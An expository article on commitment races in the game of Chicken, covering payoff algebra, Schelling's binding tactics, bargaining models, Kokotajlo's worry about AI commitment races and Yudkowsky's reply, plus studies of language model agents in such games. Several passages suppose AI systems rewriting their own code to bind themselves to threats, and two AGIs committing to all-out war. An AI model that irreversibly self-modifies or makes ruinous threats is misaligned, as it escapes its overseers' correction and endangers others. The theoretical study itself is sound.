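# Commitment Races in Chicken: Language Model Agents and the Effect of Capability

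## The game of Chicken and the advantage of committing first

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do terribly if neither gives way. It takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other down a narrow road. A driver who swerves is the "chicken", and they crash if neither swerves. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove and use it to model animals contesting a resource that only one can have. Bertrand Russell compared it in 1959 to the nuclear standoff between East and West.

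A driver can win at Chicken by visibly giving up the ability to swerve, because the other driver must then swerve to avoid a crash. Both drivers can work this out, and if each commits before learning what the other has done, they crash. Writers on AI call this rush to commit first a commitment race. The problem interests them because companies now deploy language models as agents that announce plans and act on someone's behalf, sometimes dealing with other such agents, and because it is far from obvious that smarter agents would handle it better.

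### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists describe a game by its payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values each outcome. The drivers here are Alice and Bob, and Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A game is Chicken whenever winning is better than a tie, a tie is better than yielding, and yielding is better than a crash. How a sensible player behaves also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, mostly on how bad the crash is.

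Alice's best response is the action that gives her the highest payoff given what Bob does. If Bob swerves, her best response is to go straight, which gives her 1 instead of 0. If Bob goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. The same holds for Bob. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random: Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, or Bob goes straight and Alice swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could do better by going straight.

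Nothing in the table picks between these two equilibria, and each driver prefers a different one. There is also a third, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose Bob goes straight with probability *p*. Alice then expects:

- from swerving, 0 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = −*p*
- from going straight, 1 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 1 − 11*p*

She is willing to randomise only if swerving and going straight give her the same expected payoff, which gives *p* = 0.1. The game is symmetric, so she also goes straight one time in ten. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, and they crash 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Both swerve in 81% of encounters, and one driver yields to the other in the remaining 18%.

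If the payoff for a crash is −*C* instead of −10, the same algebra gives *p* = 1/*C*, so a worse crash makes crashes much rarer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how AI research could help people and machines cooperate, uses a milder version of Chicken. Each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. With these payoffs, each driver goes straight half the time in the mixed equilibrium, so a quarter of encounters end in a crash.

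### How binding oneself wins the game

If Alice commits to going straight before Bob chooses, and Bob sees this, he can swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10. He swerves, and Alice gets 1, the best payoff in the table.

In the usual telling, she pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window. People often credit the story to the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained the tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). That book's index lists neither Chicken nor a steering wheel, though, and the wheel seems to come from Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965). Schelling's driver instead speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver, realising this, has to yield. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the committed driver has left the other the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision.

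Schelling's general claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a recollection from 1993, he wrote that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, rather than the book itself.

In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

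A commitment is a step that fixes a player's later action, or the rule by which it will act, so that the player cannot or will not change it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them, uses the word more loosely for any pledge about a future action, and calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe it. In Chicken, it is more useful to call a commitment credible only when the other player has good reason to believe it, because a driver who has only pledged not to swerve can still do so, unlike one who has thrown away the steering wheel.

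*Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, states that a commitment must be observable and irreversible. The payoffs show why it must be observable. Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel but Bob doesn't notice. He keeps playing the mixed equilibrium, driving straight one time in ten. Alice's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and Bob's expected payoff falls to −1.9.

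A player can make a commitment irreversible by removing the option to back out or by attaching a penalty to it. Dafoe and colleagues call these "hard" and "soft" devices. The steering wheel is a hard device, and the house buyer's bet is a soft one. A soft device works only if the penalty is large enough. If Alice bets that she won't swerve, and Bob goes straight anyway, she loses 1 plus the stake by swerving and 10 by going straight, so the stake must exceed 9. With a stake of 5, Bob can go straight, knowing that Alice will swerve and lose 6. Bets can also be cancelled. Schelling pointed out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

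Alice's commitment can work even if Bob is unsure that her wheel is gone. If he puts the chance that she goes straight at *q*, his expected payoff is −*q* from swerving and 1 − 11*q* from going straight, so he swerves whenever *q* is above 0.1.

### Cheap talk and threats

Although a suspicion of just over 10% is enough to make Bob swerve, Alice gives him very little information by simply announcing that she is going straight. Her announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't change the payoffs or bind her to do what she says. Whatever she plans, she wants Bob to believe she is going straight, because his swerving raises her payoff from −10 to 1 if she goes straight and from −1 to 0 if she swerves. She would make the same announcement either way, so Bob learns nothing from it, and he can make it himself. Dafoe and colleagues add that the listener may pretend not to hear, believe or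 understand the announcement, and that two players with every opportunity to talk may still collide.

Talk is more credible in games with less conflict. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters both gain by hunting the stag together, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets the same small payoff whatever the other does. A hunter who plans to go after a hare gains nothing by shouting "stag", so the other hunter has reason to believe the shout.

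The same sentence can be cheap talk from one speaker and a commitment from another, depending on how much the speaker would lose by breaking their word and whether the other side knows this. Schelling's house buyer could declare his limit so publicly that going back on it would ruin his reputation as a bargainer. If the seller understands this, the declaration alone may bind the buyer.

Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. A threat commits a player to a response if the other player does a certain thing, usually a response the player would rather not carry out when the time comes. Threats and promises are both conditional commitments, because the action depends on what the other player does or has committed to. For example, Alice might tell Bob that she will copy whatever he does, with some device to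 back it up. Bob then gets 0 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves. Alice swerves too and also gets 0, and she has had to let Bob move first. A plain commitment to go straight would have earned her 1, so a player who cares only about its own payoff has no use for this threat, but two players who wanted to avoid both the crash and the humiliation might like it very much.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different

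The lesson about commitment in Chicken does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is probably the best-known game in game theory. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

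Suppose Alice irrevocably commits to cooperate. Bob defects, because defecting gets him 1.5 and cooperating only 1. Alice gets −0.5 instead of the 0 she would have had without the commitment. Committing to defect changes nothing, since Bob already expected her to defect. Alice does better if she commits to cooperate if and only if Bob does. Bob then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so he cooperates and both get 1. Dafoe and colleagues note that such conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, since they bind a player to a more complex pattern of behaviour. In Chicken, a simple unconditional commitment is enough to win, which is a large part of why a race is a worry there.

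### Language model agents as players

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when other software treats its replies as actions in an environment, such as a market, a computer system or a game. A prompt describes the agent's goal and situation in ordinary language.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which casts the model as one of two agents in a repeated game of unknown length. In each period the model must choose ATTACK or DO_NOTHING, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the four outcomes in words, from best to worst, and the model must reply in a fixed format with an action, a message and its reasoning. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because a mutual attack ranks above being attacked while doing nothing. Swapping those two outcomes would make it Chicken. *Large language models converge on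 competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several companies on games that include Chicken and a high-stakes variant with a worse payoff for a collision.

The payoffs in such a prompt are only instructions, so a model may not weigh a crash at exactly −10. It may also respond to the story around the numbers.

A language model agent has committed if the software running the game accepts its early move and locks it in. A message such as "I will go straight" is only cheap talk if the software just passes it on. The other agent usually knows which happened only from its prompt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on game theory, has wordings for both cases. In one, the other party has sent a private message about what it intends to do, and in the other, it has signed a legally binding covenant with independent verification and damages for breach.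 In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk.

### What "capability" can mean

Whether more capable agents do better at Chicken depends on what they are more capable of.

Skill at committing means being able to bind oneself and to show others that one is bound. Much of this ability depends on things other than the player's own reasoning. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and tamper-resistant hardware among the devices that make commitments possible. Schelling imagined a population in which only the members of one cult regard "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs to it. The members win their bargains even if they are no cleverer than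 their neighbours.

Predicting the other player means working out what it will do, what it wants and whether its commitment is real. Strategic reasoning means using those predictions to choose an action, and includes deriving the 0.1 above or noticing that a commitment would improve the outcome. An agent can be good at one without being good at the other. For example, it may correctly predict that Bob will swerve and then swerve as well.

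Finally, a general benchmark score is a model's result on broad tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. It is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't directly measure any of these skills at Chicken, so a model could score higher without gaining any way to commit itself to a move.

Schelling doubted that bargaining rewards ability in the ordinary sense. He wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. In Chicken, throwing out one's steering wheel works well against a driver known for reading others perfectly, because that driver is likely to notice and swerve.

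### Selfish and collective outcomes

"Better" can refer to the selfish outcome, which is one player's payoff, or the collective outcome, which is the sum of both players' payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues draw a related distinction between the perspective of an individual pursuing its own goals and that of a planner concerned with the welfare of the whole group. The table compares the two measures for the cases above and for the case where both drivers commit.

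| Situation | Alice | Bob | Sum | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both randomise, as in the mixed equilibrium | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1% |
| Alice commits and Bob sees it | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice commits and Bob does not notice | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2 | 10% |
| Both commit to going straight | −10 | −10 | −20 | 100% |

The two drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so their expected total is −20 times the chance of a crash. A single commitment that the other driver sees therefore improves the total, because it removes the 1% risk of a crash that comes with randomising. It also decides who loses, which the total doesn't reflect. Someone who cared about equality, or about the worse-off driver, would rank both swerving above Alice's victory.

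## The argument that rational agents will race to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who respond correctly to their incentives at every step could still crash, like two drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels. He offered the argument tentatively, though by September 2020 he had added a note calling it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

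### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. He uses the word more narrowly than philosophers do, for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of the options it currently has, regardless of how those options came about. If Bob has maliciously arranged things so that Alice must lose either a little or a lot, a consequentialist Alice chooses to lose a little. Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer on principle, knowing that refusing will leave them worse off, is not a consequentialist in this sense.

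Suppose Alice and Bob are both consequentialists. If Alice learns that Bob has thrown out his steering wheel, she swerves, however unfair she thinks his tactic was. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will readily threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. Bob knows how Alice will react to his missing wheel, so he has a strong reason to throw it out.

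Alice can reason the same way about Bob. She also knows that she will swerve if she learns of his commitment while she still has a steering wheel. She therefore wants to commit before she learns what he has done, and he wants the same. But a driver who commits before learning anything may be committing against someone who already has.

Reputation often limits this. A consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money to a bully if that would lead to much more bullying later. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to work.

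### Why "first" does not mean first by the clock

Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel at noon and Bob throws out his at one o'clock. They crash even though Alice committed first, because Bob had not yet learned of her commitment when he made his own.

An agent can even give way to a commitment before the other agent makes it. If Alice can predict at noon that Bob will throw out his wheel at one o'clock whatever she does, she already knows of his commitment and gives way. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent has its own subjective timeline of what it learns and chooses. At any point on that timeline, a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

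Knowing more can therefore be a disadvantage. Bob wins if he commits while knowing nothing about Alice and she knows him well enough to predict that he will.

### Chicken, one step earlier

A game model of the race adds a stage before the drive, in which Alice and Bob simultaneously choose either to commit to going straight or to wait. Commitments always succeed, and nobody can undo them. Each driver then sees what the other did, and a driver who waited responds as well as possible. Bob therefore swerves if only Alice has committed, but they crash if both have.

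If both have waited, they are back in ordinary Chicken, and the result depends on how they play it. Assume for now that two drivers who have both waited both swerve. The new stage then has these payoffs:

| | Bob waits | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the original table with "commit" in place of "go straight" and "wait" in place of "swerve". The drivers still face the question of who yields, but one step earlier. The equilibria are also the same. Either one driver commits and the other waits, or each commits one time in ten and they crash 1% of the time.

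The assumption that two waiting drivers both swerve needs some defence, because both swerving is not an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. It could describe drivers who share a norm of courtesy towards anyone who hasn't tried to gain an advantage. But the race doesn't depend on it. If two waiting drivers play the mixed equilibrium instead, each gets −0.1 on average rather than 0, and the new stage is still a game of Chicken.

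A custom that Bob yields whenever both have waited also doesn't help. Alice then gets 1 if both wait, so committing gains her nothing if Bob waits and causes a crash if he commits. She therefore has no reason to commit. Bob can work this out, so he commits, and Alice has to swerve even though the custom favours her.

There could also be several rounds in which to commit. Suppose that a single commitment ends the contest, because the other driver sees it and yields, and that both drivers swerve if nobody has committed by the end. Let *v* be the payoff that each driver expects if both wait in the current round, and let *r* be the chance that the other driver commits in it. Then Alice expects:

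- from waiting, (1 − *r*)*v* − *r*
- from committing, 1 − 11*r*

She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives *r* = (1 − *v*)/(10 − *v*). Working backwards from the last round, where *v* is 0, gives the following results when both drivers use the same strategy:

| Rounds in which drivers can commit | Expected payoff for each | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 1.0% |
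| 2 | −0.20 | 2.0% |
| 3 | −0.29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | −0.76 | 7.6% |
| Limit as rounds increase | −1 | 10% |

Extra opportunities to commit make both drivers worse off. In the limit, each does no better than a driver who always yields. They could avoid this if one committed in the first round and the other waited, but they would need a way to agree on who commits.

### Two AIs that punish bullying

A race can end badly even if nobody is trying to take advantage of anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with broad abilities at or above the human level. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky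 solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy, and one can use all 100 while the other can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 66.7 and 33.3, two thirds of the most each can use. If the AI that can use all 100 has adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other has adopted Nash, they claim 66.7 and 50, which add up to more than 100. Each sees the other's claim as bullying. If they had adopted each other's rules, they would have claimed 50 and 33.3, leaving some energy unclaimed.

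One objection is that a clever AI would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an AI has a motive to think carefully before doing anything drastic, but also a motive to commit early, to influence others who may be learning about it. The second motive leads it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone. An AI that will eventually be very wise might therefore make its commitments while it is still foolish.

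He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking most of it, which ends the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to take the pot just before the other does.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so perhaps AIs won't either. Kokotajlo points out that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people can't commit themselves for life at will. He also thinks that AIs will find it easier to make their commitments credible, that some will be harder to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain them less. But altering her code helps Alice only if Bob can tell that the new code really controls her and that nobody will change it back.

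Kokotajlo claims that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought about preventing disastrous commitments, though he does not say that such commitments are the default outcome.

### What economists found about incompatible commitments

Economists had studied a similar problem in bargaining long before this. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) traces it to Schelling's remark that two bargainers who commit at the same time, or without knowing of each other's moves, may end up with incompatible positions. He credits Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) with the first rigorous analysis.

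In Crawford's model, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each privately learns its penalty for backing down, then decides whether to do so. They reach no agreement if both stick to their demands. Crawford found that when high penalties for backing down are sufficiently unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

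Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reproduces the result in a simpler model that makes the reason for it easier to see. Two bargainers divide a pie of size 1. By backing down, each would lose either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, so a bargainer facing the larger loss will not back down. If both back down, each gets what the other offered, and they split the remainder equally.

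Suppose the chance of being stuck is 20% for each bargainer, independently. With demands of either 0.5 or 0.6, the expected payoffs are:

| | Bob demands 0.5 | Bob demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 0.5** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.432, 0.528 |
| **Alice demands 0.6** | 0.528, 0.432 | 0.48, 0.48 |

If Bob demands 0.5, Alice gains by demanding 0.6. The chance that both are stuck and lose everything is only 4%. She gets 0.6 if only she is stuck, which has a 16% chance, and 0.55 if neither is stuck, which has a 64% chance. She also does better by demanding 0.6 if Bob does. With just these two demands, the bargainers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both end up with 0.48 instead of 0.5. Both demanding 0.6 remains an equilibrium when they can demand any share. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if the chance of being stuck is below one half.

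Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a starker conclusion. In their model, each negotiator can either stay flexible or pay a small cost to attempt a commitment. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume only that negotiators discard any strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, then repeat this with the strategies that remain. If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two, one negotiator gets everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. If attempts succeed with probability *q* < 1, the only surviving outcome is that both negotiators try to commit to taking everything, and they end in conflict with probability *q*².

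Rational negotiators have no reason to make modest commitments, because committing lowers their payoff and a modest commitment gains them nothing. For example, a negotiator who would get half the pie anyway doesn't benefit from committing to half. The remaining options are to stay flexible or to try to take everything.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each try to commit to taking the whole pie, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If neither commits, they split the pie equally. If Bob tries and Alice stays flexible, she gets half the pie when his attempt fails, for an average of 0.05 of the pie. If she also tries, she expects 0.095 minus the small cost of trying, because she sometimes succeeds when he fails. So both try, and 81% of their negotiations end in conflict.

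This does not carry over directly to Chicken. A driver who yields gets −1 instead of −10, whereas a negotiator who yields to a demand for the whole pie gets nothing, which is no better than conflict. A driver whose opponent is likely to commit therefore has a strong reason not to commit as well.

The bargaining results also depend on how commitments work. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, found that bargainers agree immediately when one of them makes an offer in each round and commitments last only one round. Dutta objects that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a negotiator whose commitment fails has to back down whatever the other side does, while a negotiator who was free to back down might prefer to stand firm.

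Disagreement disappears when Dutta lets the penalty for backing down take any value in a range, makes it the same for both bargainers, and lets both learn it almost exactly. A greedier demand then makes it harder for the other side to concede, which discourages greed. The danger in these models comes mainly from lasting commitments that bargainers make before they know how firmly each is bound.

### Committing before thinking

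As a consequentialist, Alice swerves when she sees that Bob has committed, which is why committing benefits him. She might try to escape the race by rewriting herself to be updateless, which means following whatever policy looked best before she received any information.

Suppose that Bob has already committed to going straight with probability *s*, and that otherwise he will examine Alice's policy and respond to it. If her policy is to yield to commitments, Bob will commit if he hasn't already, and she gets −1 either way. If her policy is never to swerve, she gets 1 when Bob responds by swerving and −10 when he has already committed, so her expected payoff is 1 − 11*s*. Never swerving is the better policy if *s* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

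If Alice thought the chance was 5% when she fixed her policy, she will go straight even after she sees that Bob's wheel is gone. If Bob reasoned in the same way, they crash. Neither made a mistake about the probabilities, given what they knew at the time.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. The race therefore starts when agents choose their policies, which may be long before they meet. An updateless agent still yields to the commitments it expected when it chose its policy, so agents still have an advantage if they choose before working out what others will do.

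Thinking for longer has the same drawback as looking. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think before committing. An agent that thinks for longer may choose a better policy, but it may also work out that another agent has committed, and then yield. The pressure to commit early is greatest in what Kokotajlo and others call acausal bargaining. Agents in this setting may never communicate, but they reason about each other's decisions and respond to what they predict. Kokotajlo argues that bluffing is impossible there because others are in effect observing an agent's thoughts. He once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it.

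### What history and culture might teach

Kokotajlo has since clarified that he does not expect every agent that deserves to be called rational to race to commit. On this he largely agrees with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. But Kokotajlo worries that people may build narrow consequentialists anyway, because the standard accounts of rationality are consequentialist in his sense and such agents would do well in many situations that don't involve a race.

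He also doubts that any simple decision rule that decision theorists study will handle these situations well. A wise person might do better than all such rules, because people have long faced similar problems. In some cultures, people could swear oaths unilaterally and lost a great deal of status if they broke them. Cultures have also developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding exploiters, and history offers evidence of how well those ideas worked, including between people who disagreed about what was fair. An AI could learn from this history as well as from game theory.

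Such norms would also weaken the incentive to race, which is strongest when a driver expects everyone else to yield. Suppose some drivers swerve for anyone who waits but refuse to swerve for anyone who commits, while all the others wait and yield to commitments. Alice gets 0 by waiting. By committing, she gets −10 against the drivers who refuse and 1 against the rest, so committing is worse on average than waiting if more than one driver in eleven refuses.

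Kokotajlo adds that an AI could wait until it has found a good way to bargain before thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to. This would give it time to think without discovering commitments and yielding to them.

He expects AIs to handle commitment races better than people do, but he still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. People give in to threats, and an AI that learns from them might do the same. Future threats may also be unlike any in the historical record. And two AIs that learned different ideas of fairness from that record could end up in conflict, like the two that went to war over the meaning of bullying.

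## The argument that competent agents would not race

Committing first helps a driver only if the other driver reliably yields. Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that competent agents would not reliably yield, and that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. A competent agent doesn't need to refuse to yield every time, just often enough that the other side gains nothing by committing.

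### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum Game, in which Bob proposes how to split $10 and Alice accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If Alice accepts any offer above $0, Bob can demand $9 and get it. If she rejects every demand above $5, he has no reason to ask for more, but both get nothing whenever he asks for $6, even if he believes $6 is fair.

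Yudkowsky would have Alice accept Bob's demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob's expected payoff is then slightly less than $5, so he would have done better by asking for an even split. More generally, Alice accepts any demand for *D* dollars, where *D* is more than 5, with a probability slightly below 5/*D*.

| Bob demands | Alice accepts just under | Bob expects just under | Alice expects about |
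|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% of the time | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $5 | $0.56 |

Alice can lower her probability of accepting as Bob's demand grows, by enough that his expected payoff falls the more he demands. Because her response depends only on the size of the demand, Bob gains nothing by committing early.

She also isn't trying to hurt him, which matters for Kokotajlo's story of two AIs that go to war over the meaning of bullying. One demands 66.7 units of energy, and the other thinks 50 would be fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second AI accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, or 75%. About a quarter of the time they fail to agree, which is wasteful, but they have no reason to fight over it forever. Yudkowsky says he is "not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5".

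### The same rule in Chicken

Suppose Bob has thrown away his steering wheel and Alice goes straight with probability *r*. Their expected payoffs are:

- for Bob, 1 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r* = 1 − 11*r*
- for Alice, −1 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r* = −1 − 9*r*

Bob would have got 0 if both had swerved, and 0 on average if they had tossed a coin to decide who yields. Alice therefore removes his gain by going straight with a probability just above 1/11, or about 9%.

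| Alice's response to Bob's commitment | Alice | Bob | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go straight just over one time in 11 | −1.8 | 0 | 9% |
| Always go straight | −10 | −10 | 100% |

As the previous section showed, committing is no longer worthwhile if more than one driver in eleven refuses to yield. It makes no difference to Bob whether a few drivers always refuse or every driver occasionally does.

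Refusing lowers Alice's expected payoff by about 0.8 compared with swerving. This loss stays limited even if the crash is worse, because she then needs to risk it less often. With a crash payoff of −1,000, she goes straight about once in a thousand encounters and her expected payoff is almost exactly −2. When a crash is far worse than anything else in the table, refusing lowers Alice's expected payoff by about as much as it lowers Bob's.

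Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, works through a version with a larger prize. Each driver gets −100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight alone gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Tossing a coin to decide who yields gives each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair result. Alice should therefore swerve 97% of the time against a committed rival, which gives the rival a little under 2 on average and Alice about −4. Her result is much better than the −100 she would get by never giving in, but worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving.

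### What refusing buys, and when it is wasted

Alice's policy hurts her only when somebody has committed against her. If Bob examines the policy before deciding, he sees that committing won't help him. Both drivers then swerve, and Alice gets 0 instead of the −1 she would get if she reliably yielded.

If Bob bound himself without considering her response, her refusal to yield could not have deterred him. Suppose that some of the rivals who would commit against a driver who always yields check her policy first, while the rest are already bound. A driver who always yields gets −1 against all of them. A driver who refuses just over one time in 11 gets 0 against the rivals who check and −1.8 against the rest, so this policy is better on average if more than 45% of them check. Always going straight would be better than always yielding only if more than 90% did. Randomising therefore makes refusal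 a much more reasonable bet, but the result still depends on how many rivals check.

Bob also has to be able to see Alice's policy. This may be harder than showing him a missing steering wheel, since in most encounters a driver who swerves 10 times out of 11 looks just like one who always swerves. Alice also has to stick to the policy, and a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would abandon it exactly when it called for a refusal. So Yudkowsky's alternative to racing is itself a conditional commitment, or at least a firm disposition that works like one.

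Philosophers have long asked whether it is rational to act on such a disposition. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow the island up. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Later his former owner absent-mindedly repeats the threat to get a coconut, the former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this particular threat. Yudkowsky rejects this split and holds that a rational agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted, even if another action would be better in the situation it ends up in.

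Nobody thinks that Alice should stand her ground against a falling boulder. Samin accepts that she would swerve under the decision theories he has in mind, if yielding to boulders doesn't cause more of them to fall. But he also says that she should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threat, even if its behaviour seems not to depend on hers. The problem is that if Alice yields to boulders, a bully has an incentive to make his behaviour seem equally independent of hers.

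### Whether it can hurt to know more

Kokotajlo's argument implies that knowledge can be harmful, because a driver who learns of a commitment yields to it. One reader of his essay proposed that Alice wear a blindfold. If Bob knows that she can't see whether he has removed his steering wheel, he has no reason to remove it. Kokotajlo answered that each driver might still remove the wheel because they believed the other probably wasn't wearing a blindfold.

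Yudkowsky thinks that a rational agent should never need to avoid information. He was responding to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), which argues that updateless agents can still end up in commitment races. Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, since it reacts to each piece of news as its past self would have wanted.

The counterfactual mugging, a standard thought experiment, shows how this works. Someone who can predict Alice's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is worth $450 on average. An updateless Alice who sees heads pays, even though she knows that paying now gets her nothing. Similarly, learning from Bob's code that he will certainly go straight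 doesn't force her to swerve, and she could still refuse to yield one time in 11. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for a perverse agent that punishes her for having learned something and loses by doing so.

Another participant in the discussion drew on this to advise that an AI's decision theory should never give it a reason to avoid the truth, and that other sensible agents should expect to benefit from understanding the AI. In Chicken, such an AI would first try to arrange a fair coin toss. If it found that the other driver had already committed, it would go straight often enough to make that driver regret not cooperating.

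Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn freely, and says he exaggerated when he described them as scared of information. His argument is about whether an agent should let its *actions* depend on what it learns. If Alice's action depends on Bob's, she can avoid a crash, but he can exploit the dependence by committing. If it doesn't, he can't exploit her this way, but she may crash into someone who was never going to stop. Soto argues that no rule can settle this for every agent, because the right choice depends on the agent's prior, its beliefs before it learns anything about the case.

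The 45% threshold is an example of how an updateless agent's policy depends on its priors. An Alice who initially believes that most rivals will check her policy chooses to refuse some of the time, while one who believes that most are already bound chooses to yield. A third Alice might think that nearly everyone yields and decide never to swerve. All three are updateless and do what looks best given their priors. Two drivers who start with different beliefs may therefore choose incompatible policies, and neither will revise its policy when it discovers the other's.

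Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that rational agents must avoid learning the truth. But it doesn't show that updateless agents will choose compatible policies, which they must do to avoid a crash.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the same point by distinguishing two kinds of bad commitment. In the first, an agent carelessly commits to one way of dividing things because it never thought of a fairer one. A suitably open-minded updateless agent can fix this later by doing what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. In the second, an agent deliberately ignores the other's demand when making its own, because taking it into account would weaken its bargaining position. If both agents do this, they still face an ordinary game of Chicken.

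### Rivals who do not respond

These critics accept Yudkowsky's arithmetic but disagree with him about how other agents respond to a commitment, including a commitment to refuse, and about whether agents' ideas of fairness will overlap enough for his rule to work well.

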